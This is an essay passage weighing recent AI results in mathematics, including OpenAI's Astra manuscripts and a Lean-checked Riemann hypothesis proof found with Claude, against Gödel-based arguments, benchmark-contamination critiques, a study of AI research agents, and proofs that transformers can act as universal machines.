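The foundation nevertheless writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The Astra run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000, whereas ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

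### Mathematics that nobody had done before

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. When the research group Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set, with 43 problems in Tier 4. OpenAI's model Astra scored 97.6% on these. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 98%.

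The people who set these problems already knew the answers, and a model can sometimes find the right number without being able to prove that it is right. Open problems are a harder test, because there is no answer to copy. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which an early version of Astra had produced. Each proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This reduces how much of the work was new, but it does not make the proofs wrong.

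On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a later, unnamed model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. On average, a result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean.

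Outside mathematicians have not confirmed the collection as a whole. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London read thirty in his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found only seven notable, and only one had been checked in Lean. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians has not endorsed the breakthroughs, although Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described them as confirmed by the group. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

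Experts have examined a few of the results closely. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how much the number of primes up to *x* can differ from a standard estimate. If no zero has a real part greater than *θ*, the error is at most about *x*<sup>*θ*</sup>, ignoring smaller factors. The Riemann hypothesis implies that *θ* can be 1/2, and the October manuscript claims 7/8. There are about 5 × 10<sup>77</sup> primes below 10<sup>80</sup>, and a *θ* of 7/8 limits the error in estimating that number to roughly 10<sup>70</sup>, compared with 10<sup>40</sup> under the Riemann hypothesis. No earlier theorem had established a fixed value of *θ* below 1.

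Number theorists worked through this proof within two weeks. One of them, Alexander Dunn, called it a "surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians do much of their work by finding unexpected connections between known ideas, so this is hardly a criticism. However, the result did not come from the standard procedure OpenAI used for most of the others, and people edited the text to make it readable, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes.

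The manuscript on the Unique Games Conjecture is stranger. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. The proof has a Lean version, but the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the new proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper horribly written on a first reading and its central construction completely new to her, calling it "some alien craziness".

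It is less certain that the model worked alone. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it has not released the model or the prompts. Sutherland told reporters to treat this claim as unverified until other people can repeat the work. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell how the model's success rate varies by type of problem.

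### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced in November has been checked more thoroughly. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

A computer's check of such a file is convincing only if the file proves what people think it proves. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities describe how they confirmed this. Their shared library already contained an expert-reviewed statement of the hypothesis. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly, so he had not proved an easier one. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages,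 then accepted the proof, so a bug in one of them is unlikely to have let a mistake through. Sutherland found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

The same article reports that on 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. We can infer little about the proof from this, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

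This was joint work, so it does not show what Claude could have done alone. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. His account suggests that Claude did a large part of the difficult work, but he has an interest in his employer's success, and nobody can yet say exactly how he and Claude divided the work.

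### What this leaves of the Gödel argument

A simple program could in principle have found Alpöge's proof by checking every possible Lean file in order of length, just as a Turing machine can list all the theorems of a formal system. So no theorem about computability was ever a reason to think machines could not prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The difficulty was that trying every possible file would take far too long. Mathematicians manage because they can tell which few ideas are worth trying, and many people thought this required an insight that machines lacked. The checked results are strong evidence that machines have insight in the sense of being able to find a proof without searching blindly. But "insight" can also mean the experience of seeing why something is true, and no proof could show whether a machine has that.

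These results don't refute Lucas's argument, because he denied only that one machine could reproduce all mind-like behaviour. All the theorems that Lean has checked from its standard axioms belong to one formal system. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that no AI system can ever prove in it. But a mathematician can be sure that this sentence is true only by being sure that the system is consistent, so the usual objection to Lucas still applies too.

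The results are more awkward for Penrose, who holds that mathematicians need non-computable processes to understand mathematics. He could answer that machines reach the same theorems in some other way. But then he could no longer cite mathematicians' theorems as evidence for such processes, and would need to find something else that mathematicians achieve and machines do not.

### The case against the benchmarks

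Landgrebe and Smith argue in their 2026 paper that we can learn little about intelligence from scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. One problem is contamination, which means that the answers were in a model's training data. In one study they cite, commercial models could guess a wrong option that the researchers had hidden from a multiple-choice question, which is hard to explain unless the models had been trained on the question. A review of 55 studies found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination.

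Another problem is that developers can aim for a high score directly. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Even if all the versions were equally good, one would score highest by chance.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. It found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, but many of the flawed tests lower it by rejecting correct solutions.

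Landgrebe and Smith then turn to SWE-bench Pro, whose designers tried to prevent contamination. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder. OpenAI has since reported a score of 80.3%, so the early low score did not show a lasting limit.

OpenAI also judged about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks to be broken, which makes the higher score hard to interpret. If correct solutions always failed the broken tasks, they could score at most about 70%. A score of 80.3% on the full set would mean the model passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these may have had tests so lax that a wrong solution could pass, or descriptions so vague that the model had to guess what the tests checked for. Part of the benchmark is public, so later models may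 also have been trained on some of the solutions. The rise is good evidence of progress, but the exact figure is unreliable.

These criticisms apply much less to open problems. No model could have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none was available. A model can still borrow ideas, as the experts on the August results complained. After OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, Alpöge and fellow mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of using their data and ideas. OpenAI denied it, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). But a model that borrows an idea still has to turn it into a complete proof.

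Claude's part in a new 17-million-line proof is also hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on unfamiliar word sequences. They could reply that mathematics follows explicit rules and so belongs with what they call logic systems, while their argument was about the non-ergodic world of conversation and everyday life. The ARC games follow fixed rules too. Success in mathematics and games therefore does not refute their main claim, though it shows that a machine can go well beyond repeating what it has seen.

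They write that the audits, by exposing bad tests, weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but provide no evidence that it is impossible. They concede in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output.

### Research without an answer key

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence against current systems. Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the resulting studies. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave a similar result.

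A program can check whether a model's mathematical proof is valid, and a programmer's tests can do something similar for code. But no program can decide whether an experiment answers an interesting question or whether its results justify the conclusion. The two rejections suggest that the agents were much better at carrying out research than at this kind of judgement, which people need in most professions.

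Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and both models are older than Astra. The study shows that those agents did not match the researchers, but not whether a later system could. It is still evidence against inferring from the mathematical results that machines can now do every kind of research.

### Whether language models are universal machines

Some people offer a more general reason to expect success at the remaining tasks. They argue that language models are universal machines. A language model predicts the next token of a text, adds it to the text and repeats. In 2019 Jorge Pérez and his colleagues proved that a transformer, the type of neural network in most current language models, can simulate any Turing machine. Their proof assumes that the network can produce as many intermediate tokens as it needs and calculate with unlimited precision.

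Real models have neither advantage. They store each number with a fixed number of digits and can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A model with 100,000 different tokens and room for a million of them can receive at most about 10<sup>5,000,000</sup> different full-length texts. Because this number is finite, a model that always responds to the same text in the same way has a limited memory and cannot be a universal machine by itself.

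Every real computer has the same limitation, and the remedy is more storage. In 2023 the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans connected Google's language model Flan-U-PaLM to an external memory. A simple program fetched text from the memory, gave it to the model and stored the reply. Without further training, the model could carry out the rules of a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Such a machine has at most 30 rules, so Schuurmans only had to write prompts that made the model respond correctly in each case.

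In 2024 he and his colleagues dropped the separate memory program and let Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro add its output to the end of an unlimited text, from which it later read its next input. They checked that it correctly applied each of the 2,027 rules needed to imitate a universal machine. They concluded from the Church-Turing thesis that the model could carry out any effective method with this setup. This is a proper use of the thesis because the conclusion covers only effective methods.

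The result depends on the model always choosing its most probable next token. Many chatbots choose partly at random, and even rare errors add up over a long computation. A model that gets one step in a thousand wrong has about a 0.005% chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake. With one error in a million steps, the chance is about 99%.

Writing out intermediate steps also affects what a transformer can compute. A transformer does a fixed amount of processing for each token, so it cannot do a long calculation if it answers immediately. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that transformers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the input can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of intermediate steps can grow as a fixed power of that length. Without those steps, they can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve, and most computer scientists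 believe that many problems in P are not among them.

We can't predict from any of these proofs how well a model will draft a contract or run an experiment. Flan-U-PaLM with external memory could follow any program, as the Commodore 64 could, but somebody would still have to supply the right one. GPT-5.5 and Astra could both follow the instruction table of a universal Turing machine if they had enough memory and made no mistakes, yet one scored 0.43% on the ARC games and the other 62.7%.
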